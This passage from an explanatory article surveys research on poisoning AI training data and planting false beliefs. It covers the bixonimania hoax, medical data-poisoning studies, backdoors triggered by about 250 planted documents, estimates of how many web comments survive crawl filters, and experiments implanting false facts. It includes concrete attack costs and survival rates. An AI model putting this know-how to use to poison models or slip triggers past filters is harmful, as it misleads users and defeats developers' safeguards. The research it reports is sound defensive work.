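Chatbots were still giving inconsistent answers about the invented disease in March 2026, but several gave correct ones soon after the *Nature* feature appeared in April. By then, news reports describing the hoax were easy to find, and the companies may also have intervened.

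The form of the papers probably helped as well. They have abstracts, significance tests and reference lists, which include earlier studies of bixonimania that cannot exist. The admissions of fakery appear in the methods, results and acknowledgements, but not in either abstract. A search system that passes only the abstract to a chatbot would therefore give it what looks like ordinary medical prose, and a hurried person who read only the abstract would miss the admissions too. Quality classifiers would also be unlikely to reject such a page.

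Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a larger test of how models treat medical language. Omar and colleagues took real hospital discharge notes and added one false recommendation to each, such as telling patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Several models accepted the milk as ordinary advice. Klang, one of the senior researchers, concludes that these models respond more to how a claim is written than to whether it is correct. The false text was in the prompt, so the test resembles retrieval more than training. Models also repeated some of the Reddit health myths included in the test, so they can accept falsehoods that aren't written in a clinical style.

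### Learned or looked up

Osmanovic Thunström presents the experiment as a lesson about training data. She told Scientific American that she planned it with Common Crawl in mind, and she saw the chatbots' answers as a sign that nobody had filtered out her text. The timing suggests a different explanation for the first answers, because Gemini and Copilot described the disease within about six weeks of the first blog post, and developers usually need months to filter a crawl, train a model on it and test the result.

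On 27 April 2024, the AI search engine Perplexity stated that bixonimania affects one person in 90,000. The machine-learning preprint, which contains that figure, had gone online the day before. The figure may also have been in the March blog posts, but either way Perplexity almost certainly looked it up.

Chatbots were still suggesting the disease in 2025, but these later answers are harder to explain because companies had by then released models whose training data could have included all four texts. To find out whether a model had learned the word, somebody would have had to ask it with web search switched off. New models can't be tested cleanly this way, because their training data will also contain articles about the hoax.

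Preprints.org withdrew the trial, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* (2024), on 10 April 2026 because of its "fabricated and non-authentic content". Withdrawal helps only where a chatbot was looking the paper up. A falsehood the chatbot had learned in training would be harder to remove.

### From a preprint to a medical journal

By the time of the withdrawal, the disease had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In November 2024, *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra. They examined 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, known medically as periorbital melanosis (POM), at a hospital in northern India. In the discussion, they cite the fake trial and call bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure".

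The sentence fits the surrounding text only in its wording. A disease caused by screens would help explain why patients with severe dark circles reported 6.6 hours of screen time on average, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases. But Banchhor and colleagues define dark circles as brown or dark brown patches, while the fake trial is about pink eyelids, which it labels "periorbital hyperpigmentation". A search for that term would bring up the trial, but anyone who read it would have ruled it out as a source.

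The claim also became firmer in the *Cureus* paper. According to the preprint on the fake trial, further research was warranted, but the *Cureus* paper says such research "is underway". Smithsonian magazine takes the citation as a sign that the researchers had not read the preprint. Osmanovic Thunström suspects a wider habit of relying on AI for references without checking them, but it is not known whether a chatbot suggested this one, and the researchers could have found it through an ordinary search.

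*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. In that time, a chatbot that looked up bixonimania could find a study of real patients in a peer-reviewed journal as well as a preprint by unknown authors. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the models more likely to present the disease as real. That is plausible, but she does not compare their answers before and after the paper came out in November 2024.

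The danger is counting one source as two. Suppose a doctor puts the odds that a newly named condition is real at 1 to 10, and that a preprint normally multiplies such odds by 3 and a journal article by 10. If the two are independent evidence, they raise the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. But if the article merely repeats the preprint, it adds no evidence, and the odds are 3 to 10, or 23%. A reader can discover the repetition by following the article's reference to the preprint. A model trained on both texts, or a chatbot that summarises them, may treat them as independent evidence.

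A falsehood from the web can in this way return to AI systems through human literature, in a more convincing form. A developer who trusted journals but not blogs or preprints would have excluded all four of the team's texts but included the *Cureus* paper. Retraction only partly fixes this, because a copy that a crawler saved before March 2026 carries no retraction notice.

### Misinformation about well-documented medicine

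People who spread medical falsehoods are more likely to make false claims about vaccines or common medicines than to promote a disease that doesn't exist. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues tested whether a small amount of misinformation can still do harm on such subjects, where reliable text is plentiful. Unlike Osmanovic Thunström, they altered the training data themselves, so retrieval cannot explain their results. They also compared the altered models with controls.

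The researchers used the Pile, an open collection of training text, and chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The technology site TechSpot reports that the Pile contained more than 14 million references to these 60 topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing medical misinformation and substituted it for 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered data produced more misinformation on the targeted topics. They also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

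That spillover suggests that a model may not be able to learn to recognise an unreliable source and keep its claims separate. The fake articles resembled ordinary medical writing, so the model may have had little to distinguish them by.

The researchers then lowered the share of false tokens in the training data to 0.001%, or one in 100,000. TechSpot reports that over 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information, while *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers at this level. The 7% figure includes mistakes that a model trained on clean data would also have made, so the increase better measures the poisoning's effect.

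Much of the Pile has nothing to do with medicine, so false text that makes up 0.001% of the collection can be a much larger share of the text on one medical topic. If the 60 topics were equally common and each document dealt with only one, each topic would take up 0.075% of the collection. If all the false text were on one topic, it would make up about one in 75 documents on that topic. Its share of the text on the disputed point would be higher still, because many documents mention a medicine without discussing whether it is safe.

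Four short texts were enough to define bixonimania for AI systems because no other text described it. On established medical topics, where accurate text also existed, false text made harmful answers more common, but the great majority of answers remained sound. Such an attack is still cheap. Alber and colleagues estimate that reaching the same share of the training data of Llama 2, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, which a language model could write for less than $100. That is 20 million tokens, or about 500 per article. The estimate doesn't cover the harder task of getting all those articles through a developer's filters.

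### What the standard tests missed

The poisoned models did as well as the controls on all five medical benchmarks tested. This can happen when few questions concern the poisoned topic. For example, if 10 questions in a 1,000-question exam concern that topic and the model gets 5% more of them wrong, its expected score falls by half a question. Medical benchmarks also consist largely of multiple-choice questions, and a model can choose the right option but still write something harmful when a patient asks an open-ended question.

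According to TechSpot, neither more careful prompts nor instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and responses, repaired the poisoned models. This suggests that post-training may not easily correct what a model has learned from propaganda. However, instruction tuning mostly teaches a model how to respond to requests, so training on corrections of the specific false claims might work better.

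Alber and colleagues had more success checking the models' answers. They used a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores validated facts as links between medical terms, such as a link from a drug to a disease it treats. A program picks out the medical terms in a model's answer, looks for the stated relationships in the graph, and flags any statement the graph doesn't support.

NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, reports that this screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. Artsi and colleagues give an F1 score of 85.7%, a measure that combines the share of harmful passages caught with the share of flagged passages that are harmful. These figures imply that roughly one in five flags fell on a harmless passage. A clinic might accept that rate of false alarms, but it would still need another check to catch the 8% of harmful passages that the screen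 missed.

The screen examines only the finished answer, so it works the same way whether a model learned a falsehood or looked it up. It should also work well against an invented disease like bixonimania, which would not be in the graph. A newly discovered disease would be missing too, so curators have to keep the graph up to date. If they did that by automatically extracting facts from journals, bixonimania could have entered the graph through the *Cureus* paper, and the screen would then have confirmed it.

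## How many planted documents it takes

Alber and colleagues estimated that poisoning Llama 2 to the same degree would take 40,000 articles, assuming that the effect depends on the share of false text in the training data. On that assumption, a model trained on ten times as much text would take 400,000, and the largest models would be the hardest to poison. If the effect depends instead on the number of planted documents, a larger corpus gives no extra protection.

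Early research measured planted material as a share of the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed that outsiders could get material into the large public collections that developers use for training. The researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two such collections for $60. They warned the maintainers of ten collections, and six adopted a check the researchers recommended.

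Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted. Three of the four planted behaviours were still measurable after post-training, including a tendency to favour certain products and to get certain factual comparisons wrong. The simplest behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger, survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens were planted. But because every model trained on the same amount of text, the experiments could not separate the effect of the number of planted documents from the effect of their share.

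### The same 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues separated the effect of the number of planted documents from that of their share of the training text. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

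They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average prediction penalty and is high when text is unpredictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 planted documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, while answers to prompts without the trigger stayed normal. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not take hold at any size.

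The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. This twentyfold drop in share made no clear difference.

Larger models may learn more from each example, which could have hidden some effect of the extra clean text. To check this, the researchers trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. The backdoor still appeared after about the same number of planted documents. Zhang and colleagues' results also fit this finding when their shares are converted into token counts. Their gibberish backdoor clearly worked from 1 million planted tokens, and the next lower amount they tried was 100,000. Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 tokens and failed with 168,000.

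The number of planted examples was also the most important factor in later training. Souly and colleagues trained a chat model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on this backdoor.

In its account of the study, Anthropic explains that the team chose gibberish because it is easy to measure in a base model. They did not test whether this backdoor survives post-training. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. And 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a more complex behaviour tied to a trigger could survive clean post-training and grew stronger in larger models, but that 2,500 documents produced only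 a slight effect.

### Why a false belief is a different case

A trigger phrase of this kind almost never occurs in ordinary text, so the attacker in effect creates a data void and fills it with planted documents. However large the rest of the corpus is, the phrase is almost always followed by gibberish in the training data.

A false claim about a real subject competes with true statements on the same question, and a larger corpus contains more of these statements. The table shows how 250 planted documents would affect a frequency-matching model in a small corpus and in one 20 times as large. In this hypothetical example, the small corpus contains 1,000 true statements on the question, and each planted document makes the false claim once.

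| What the 250 documents plant | Competing statements | Planted response |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger, small corpus | 0 | 100% |
| Gibberish after a trigger, large corpus | 0 | 100% |
| False claim, small corpus | 1,000 | 20% |
| False claim, large corpus | 20,000 | 1.2% |

Someone would have to plant 5,000 documents to keep the false claim at 20% in the large corpus. This calculation doesn't account for how quickly a model learns. A model that only matched frequencies would learn the trigger from a single document, but 100 documents were too few for Souly and colleagues' models to learn it.

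An invented disease is more like the trigger than like an ordinary falsehood, because nobody else has written about it. That suggests the number of pages needed to teach a model about bixonimania would not grow much with the size of the corpus.

True statements also make an AI system less likely to repeat false ones when it looks information up. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) describes tests in which models answered questions from a shared store of notes. When the only note on a subject was false, the models repeated it 97% to 99% of the time. When the store also held a true note, 15% of answers gave only the false value. With three or more false notes and one true note, that figure rose to 42%. The tests did not change the models' weights, so the result is only an analogy for training.

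A backdoor also has to work in only one situation, while a belief can affect answers to many different questions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models on text that included 1,000 false statements about the capital of each of several countries. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital to the true one at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers then ran a guessing game in which a fixed rule used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick the capital from eight cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements.

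The figure of 250 documents that DFRLab cited is therefore weak evidence of how many it takes to teach a model a false claim. *Believe It or Not* (2025) gives a typical range of 2,000 to 10,000 documents for false facts taught in later training, and more for implausible ones.

### From a web comment to a training corpus

Planting text is easier if the planter doesn't need a website. Many sites let readers add comments, and a crawler may save those along with the page. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment would end up in a training corpus. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

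P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters).

They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages sampled from Common Crawl. To avoid interfering with real sites, they put test comments into saved copies of the pages instead of posting them. The software that strips menus and layout code kept 71.9% of these comments. The filters behind Olmo 3's training data then passed 5.5% of the pages. General rules passed 28.8% of them, the language filter 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality classifier 47.1% of what was left. The result is

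0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

If each planted document has a 0.0013 probability of surviving, it takes about *n* / 0.0013 attempts for *n* documents to survive. For 250 documents, that is roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

The figure of 190,000 may mislead in both directions. About 97% of the attempts fail because the page has no comment section, so the number of comments posted would be far smaller. But in a larger sample, only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and counting only those pages would raise the total to about 820,000. The estimate also leaves out protections against automated posting that don't show in a saved page, and moderators who delete a comment before a crawler arrives.

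A larger problem is that the number 250 comes from much longer documents. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the test comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. So 250 comments would contain about 12,500 tokens, 3% of the amount that produced the backdoor. Nobody has tested whether the number of documents or the amount of text matters more, but if the amount of text does, it would take millions of attempts.

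The filters are a weak defence against comments because they score a whole page, so a short comment usually passes or fails with the article above it. For the same reason, tailoring a comment to the filters should not help much. Graf and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise test comments to suit the filters, and the comments did not survive significantly more often. Advertisements were harmless because they load through programs that Common Crawl does not run. The saved pages had more than a million advertising slots, and none contained an advertisement in text form.

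Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters. Random gibberish survived in only 1.2% of the rewritten documents, but planted claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%. At these rates, the earlier estimate rises to about 15 million attempts for 250 gibberish documents to survive, and about 285,000 for 250 documents with a claim. Rewriting therefore removes nearly all the gibberish, the kind of poison that needs the fewest documents, but keeps most of the false claims, which are already in fluent prose.

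### Planted preferences before and after post-training

Graf and colleagues also measured what surviving comments do to a model. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing planted exchanges that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. The exchanges made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. The researchers then tested each model on pairs of unseen sentences that were identical except that the rivals' names were swapped, and recorded how often it gave a higher probability to the version favouring the same side as the planted exchanges. Finally, they trained the models on ordinary chat and safety examples without planted text and repeated the test.

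The table shows the change at the highest dose, compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size.

| Model size | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 65M | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 150M | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260M | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709M | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +19.0 | +2.6 |

In the largest base model, the rival favoured by the planted text won 71.5% of comparisons, up from 52.5% without that text. Post-training removed most of this shift, although it was not designed to correct these preferences. The remaining 2.6 percentage points could be chance, because they amount to fewer than two of the 60 test comparisons (20 for each of three pairs of rivals).

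The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. If that trend continued, planted preferences of this kind would hardly show in a commercial chatbot. But 1.3 billion parameters is small by current standards, and Zhang and colleagues could still measure planted preferences and factual errors after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Instruction tuning also did not repair Alber and colleagues' medical models. The three teams used different post-training data and tests, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

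The test also cannot show whether post-training erased the preference or only stopped it from appearing in chat-style answers. If the preference is still in the weights, further training might bring it back.

### When clean data strengthens a poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which clean text made a poison stronger. The calculations so far do not account for this possibility.

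Their main experiment relies on a model's ability to pick up a trait from the output of another copy of itself, even when the output has nothing to do with the trait. They instructed one copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. Every prompt for these lists contained the same user's name. A second copy trained only on the lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After this training, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name and never otherwise.

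Longer training on the 5,000 lists alone did not produce the effect. The planted lists always combined the same task with the same name, so the model could not tell which of the two went with German. The clean lists showed that the task alone did not, which left the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the fraction of the trait that the model shows when it sees the name:

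*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀).

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of planted and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the planted ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for the model to learn to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. The researchers set *a* to 50 and *c* to 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 planted examples alone give *L* = 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 76%. With only 500 planted examples and the same clean data, *L* is 25%. Because the constants were not measured, the closeness of 76% to the observed 72% is weak evidence for the formula.

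The effect also appeared with ordinary text. After training on 600 requests from one named user, each answered with an obsolete bird name, the model replied to that user like a 19th-century writer at most 10% of the time. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names, raised that rate to 71.9%.

The German effect appeared only under narrow conditions. It needed about 500 planted examples, and it disappeared when the prompts left out the name or when general instructions replaced the clean number lists. Clarke and colleagues worked mostly with small language models in later training and did not test pretraining.

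If nothing distinguishes the pages that make a false claim, true text that contradicts the claim should therefore not strengthen it. But if the false pages share a recognisable feature, such as one outlet's style, clean text might teach a model to repeat the claim only where that feature appears. The falsehood would then be harder to find, because ordinary questions would not bring it out. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data on its own could also wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

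### When the count matters and when the share matters

Graf and colleagues' base models provide a further test. The team trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same number of planted tokens made up a much smaller share of a larger model's training text.

| Planted tokens | Share of training text | Model size | Shift towards the planted favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 0.01% | 65M | +9.5 points |
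| 284,000 | 0.001% | 709M | +11.1 |
| 2.6 million | 0.1% | 65M | +18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 0.01% | 709M | +17.6 |

A tenfold difference in share hardly mattered when the number of planted tokens was similar. Other combinations matched less well. For example, about 600,000 tokens shifted the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11.2. Model size also varied with share, and a larger model's faster learning may make up for some of the dilution.

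The planted preference may follow the number of planted documents, as a backdoor does, because few web pages directly compare Renault with Citroën for driving on rough roads. The unpoisoned models were close to 50% on such questions, so their training text had given them little reason to favour either company. Because these questions are nearly data voids, the experiment does not show how 250 or even 250,000 planted documents would affect a claim that thousands of reliable pages contradict.

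For a claim of that kind, the planted documents' share of the text is a better guide than their number, but only text on the same question counts, as the example of the little-known medicine showed.

The planted documents' share of the whole corpus matters for a model's general quality. By the reasoning used for Peng and Jin's random tokens, noise that makes up a share *s* of the training text adds −log(1 − *s*) to the penalty on ordinary text. At 0.00016%, the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model, this is less than two millionths, so a standard test of quality would not reveal the 250 documents. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan measured such damage in small models trained on partly corrupted text in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026). The relative rise in perplexity on clean text was roughly proportional to a power of the corrupted share, and the exponent changed with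 model size and training length.

DFRLab found 40,000 Pravda pages in Common Crawl, far more than 250, but the count alone is weak evidence of how they affect what a model learns about subjects that other outlets also cover. When only pro-Kremlin sources describe a minor incident, though, a few hundred pages that survive filtering might be enough for a base model to learn the story, however large the corpus.

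## How deeply a model believes false documents

A model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it only when asked, or may also rely on it to work out other answers. Suppose a model has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. If it can only repeat the figure, it will still program a bakery's oven normally, but if the figure has become part of its world model, it will set the oven too hot and burn the cakes. Many people use chatbots for summaries, plans and computer code, where nobody asks about the false claim directly.

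Researchers often use the word "beliefs" loosely for what a model has learned. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* points out that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than clear-cut beliefs that someone could look up. A model can show some of these tendencies and lack others, so whether it appears to believe a falsehood depends on the test.

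### Implanted claims under challenge

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested several of these tendencies with 24 false claims. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, such as news stories and textbook passages. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, a finished chat model, on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible news, such as a golfer turning down an offer to join a rival tour, to violations of basic science, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

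The researchers gave each model tasks that depended on the claim but did not mention it. The model that had learned the false baking temperature had to write software for an oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models usually gave answers that fitted the falsehood, except on the most implausible claims. The false law of gravity even changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

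Success on these tasks alone does not show deep belief, because a model that was not trained on the documents did about as well when its instructions contained the false claim. The two kinds of model differed more when researchers challenged them. The researchers told the models that they had recently been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models trained on the documents mostly kept to the claim, and some tried to persuade the other model of it, while those that had only read it in their instructions often abandoned it.

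Longer reasoning did not help much either. Slocum and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-32B, write up to about 1,200 tokens of critical analysis before answering, and it changed its position in 10% of cases or fewer. In one answer, it noted that 350°F is the common advice but still chose 450°F.

This consistency had limits. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but flagged it as an error when asked to find mistakes in a text. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that implanted beliefs may depend on context in this way, or that the model may only be playing a role. Role-play probably doesn't explain most of the results, because models explicitly told to pretend did much worse once they also had to scrutinise their answers.

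### What makes a false claim take hold

Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000. Belief typically emerged at 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens. With 10,000 documents, the models accepted the more plausible claims in most direct tests, while acceptance of the least plausible claims rose further with more documents. The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim explained about 60% of the variation in how well the training worked.

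The variety of the documents mattered as much as their number. When all 40,000 were paraphrases of a single account, the models were about as wrong on direct questions as before, but they used the false claim much less in indirect tasks. This suggests that a network such as Pravda, which publishes the same article at many addresses, may teach a model to repeat a claim without connecting it to much else. A government that controls a country's whole press can support a claim with reports, commentary and background, which is closer to the researchers' more varied documents.

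The models learned a claim about equally well whether the documents named famous institutions, invented ones or none. A warning at the top of every document that its contents were false also had little effect, except on the least plausible claims. The models learned the other claims even though they could recognise the warning when asked about it.

That result suggests that the jokes in the bixonimania preprints offer weak protection, because a model could read the admission that a study is invented and still learn that the disease is real. It is also evidence against the idea that a model will learn false claims only as things written on unreliable pages. However, models can sometimes learn to assert a claim only in a particular context. When the researchers trained a model on conversations with instructions to pretend that the claim was true, it stopped asserting the claim once they removed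 the instructions.

### From the right answer to the wrong one

The chat models in these experiments had already finished their training. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tracked how the models' beliefs changed during it. They chose 52 simple questions and gave each a plausible wrong answer, such as "tiger" for the fastest land animal. They trained the models only on statements about these questions, in styles from encyclopedia entries to forum posts, and varied the share of statements that gave the wrong answer.

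When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. They gave it 27% to 33% of the time when half the statements were false, and more than 55% of the time when at least 90% were. The share of answers that matched neither option stayed mostly between 25% and 35%. If we take that share as 30% throughout, the false answer made up about 10% of the remaining answers when 10% of the statements were false, and about 43% when half were. The models therefore came close to matching the frequencies in their new training text, but their answers still leaned somewhat toward what they had learned before.

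Churina and colleagues conclude that the training replaced the right answer rather than just making the models less certain. The steady share of unclear answers only partly supports this, because a model that had no preference between "cheetah" and "tiger" would still name one and so would not count as unclear. The better evidence is that the models' internal preference switched from the right answer to the wrong one, often abruptly after a long stable period.

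The models could also generate justifications for the wrong answers. Early in training, one model's justification for a false atomic number for helium was that helium has four protons. Later, the explanations became repetitive, but the wrong answer remained. The repetition may be partly due to the narrow training text, which contained only the test questions in different forms.

To see whether the change could be undone, the researchers copied the original model's internal state into the altered model at a single layer. This restored the preference for the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases, mostly when they copied it into the later layers. This doesn't show that the altered model still contained the right answer, because the state copied from the original model may have supplied it.

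### Guess the Capital

In their guessing game about falsified capitals, Tian and Rizoiu found that a model may still act on the right answer even when it gives the wrong one and can justify it.

The eight cities in each round are the true capital, the false one and six others. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. Each city belongs to a different combination of the groups named in the questions, and the fixed rule picks the city whose combination best fits the answers. Since the rule never changes and uses only these answers, the pick can change only if the model's answers do.

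Any two cities' combinations differ on four of the seven questions. The false capital can beat the true one only if the model's answers match it on at least three of those four, or on two if the tie-break favors it, so one wrong answer is not enough.

For comparison, Tian and Rizoiu trained another copy of each model on the same text, but with statements giving the true capitals. Without this control, they could have blamed the falsehoods for damage that any further training would cause. In a related experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 77.4% to 73.0% after training with a false capital, and almost as far, to 73.3%, after training with the true one.

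The table shows results for six of the eight models after 1,000 added statements per country. In the last two columns, the first figure is for truthful training and the second is for false training.

| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly | False capital picked in game | True capital picked in game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
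| Llama 3.1, 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear, 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The direct test records only which of two capitals a model rates as more likely, so it exaggerates how firmly the models believed the falsehood. This explains part of the gap between the direct answers and the game. In companion experiments, the two smallest models gave the false capital an average of only 61% and 57% of the probability split between the two capitals. Their training text still contained 465 true statements per country alongside the 1,000 false ones, so a model that matched those frequencies would have given the false capital 68%.

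The form of the question explains much of the remaining gap. The smallest model chose the false capital every time when given two cities and 94.5% of the time when given eight. When asked in a single question whether the capital belonged to a group, it gave the answer that fit the false capital 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% after truthful training. The full game showed a similar rise of about 15 points, so little of the gap comes from the game allowing an occasional wrong answer.

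The false statements in this experiment were short sentences built from five templates. Slocum and colleagues got much deeper effects from long, varied documents, and saw indirect use fall when they replaced those documents with paraphrases. The two papers are therefore consistent, because repeating a sentence mostly changes the model's answer to the question that sentence addresses, while varied text can also change the reasoning around it. Model size may also have contributed to the difference, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama is larger than any of the models that played the game.

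Even an isolated falsehood can affect a model's other answers if the model uses it in its reasoning. When Tian and Rizoiu asked one model for the currency used in France's capital, it correctly answered the euro, but when they asked it to name the capital first, it wrote London and then the pound sterling. Three 1.5-billion-parameter models answered 231 questions of this kind in both formats. They gave the false city's currency, continent or other attribute 63 times when they named the capital first, and once when they did not. A chatbot that writes out its reasoning may therefore use a false fact that would not have affected a quick answer. The two prompts also differed in wording and permitted length, so the comparison is not exact.

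### Correct answers and changed decisions

A model can also prefer the true fact in a direct test but still switch to the false one in a game. With 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, the two smallest Qwen models still preferred the true capital in direct tests in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three training runs). In the 375 games about these capitals, the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one 26 times, compared with about 3 switches between two truthfully trained copies. The larger of the two switched 12 times, compared with 1.5.

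The direct test again missed a large change. For the facts that the smallest model still got right, the true capital's average lead had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale, which made it only about 16% more likely per token than the false one. For the facts the model got wrong, the false capital led by 0.30. The lead had shifted almost equally far in both groups of facts, and the two groups affected the model's decisions by about the same amount.

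Training on false documents also caused wrong decisions that had no visible connection with the falsehood. Gemma 2 picked the true capital 26.4 points less often but the false capital only 10.3 points more often, so checking only for the false capital would miss more than half of the damage. When some of a model's answers fit the true city and others fit the false one, a third city can match the answers best overall.

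### An arson story without its number

Real propaganda usually combines a factual claim with a story. During Australia's bushfires in January 2020, Facebook users posted that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people, many for lesser matters, and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages based on these posts, which made up 1.76% of the training text. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. They trained each version three times and gave each resulting model 12 open questions about the fires, such as a request for a short news brief. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of the 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, compared with 3 after training on the corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text.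 Thirteen of those 15 answers were to questions that didn't mention arson.

Only 7 of the 15 answers that told the false story gave the false number of arrests, 183. Others gave 13 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed 8 of the 15.

A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately. When the training passages described "arrests for arson", the claim that there were arrests appeared in 7 of 12 answers if the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 8 of 12 if they gave 183. When the passages described charges, the claim never appeared with either number. The models learned the story from the wording, even when the number was correct. A fact-checker who corrected only the number in such a post would leave most of its effect on a model.

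The false number, 183, could also influence decisions after the models had mostly stopped repeating it. The researchers asked how many people police had charged and checked whether each reply exceeded 50 or 100. The true figure exceeds neither. Between two points in training, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong results rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. The false posts do not explain all of these errors, because models trained on neutral text also ended with 68 wrong results, often because they answered 133. Models trained on corrected posts ended with 48.

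The case covers one story and one small model, and results varied widely across the three training runs. The model asserted that there had been arrests in 2 to 8 of 12 answers, depending on the run. The comparison between wordings is more reliable because it came out the same way in every run.

### What correction repairs

Further training on other text did not remove the false capitals. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu continued training the models on text that left out the affected countries, and false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

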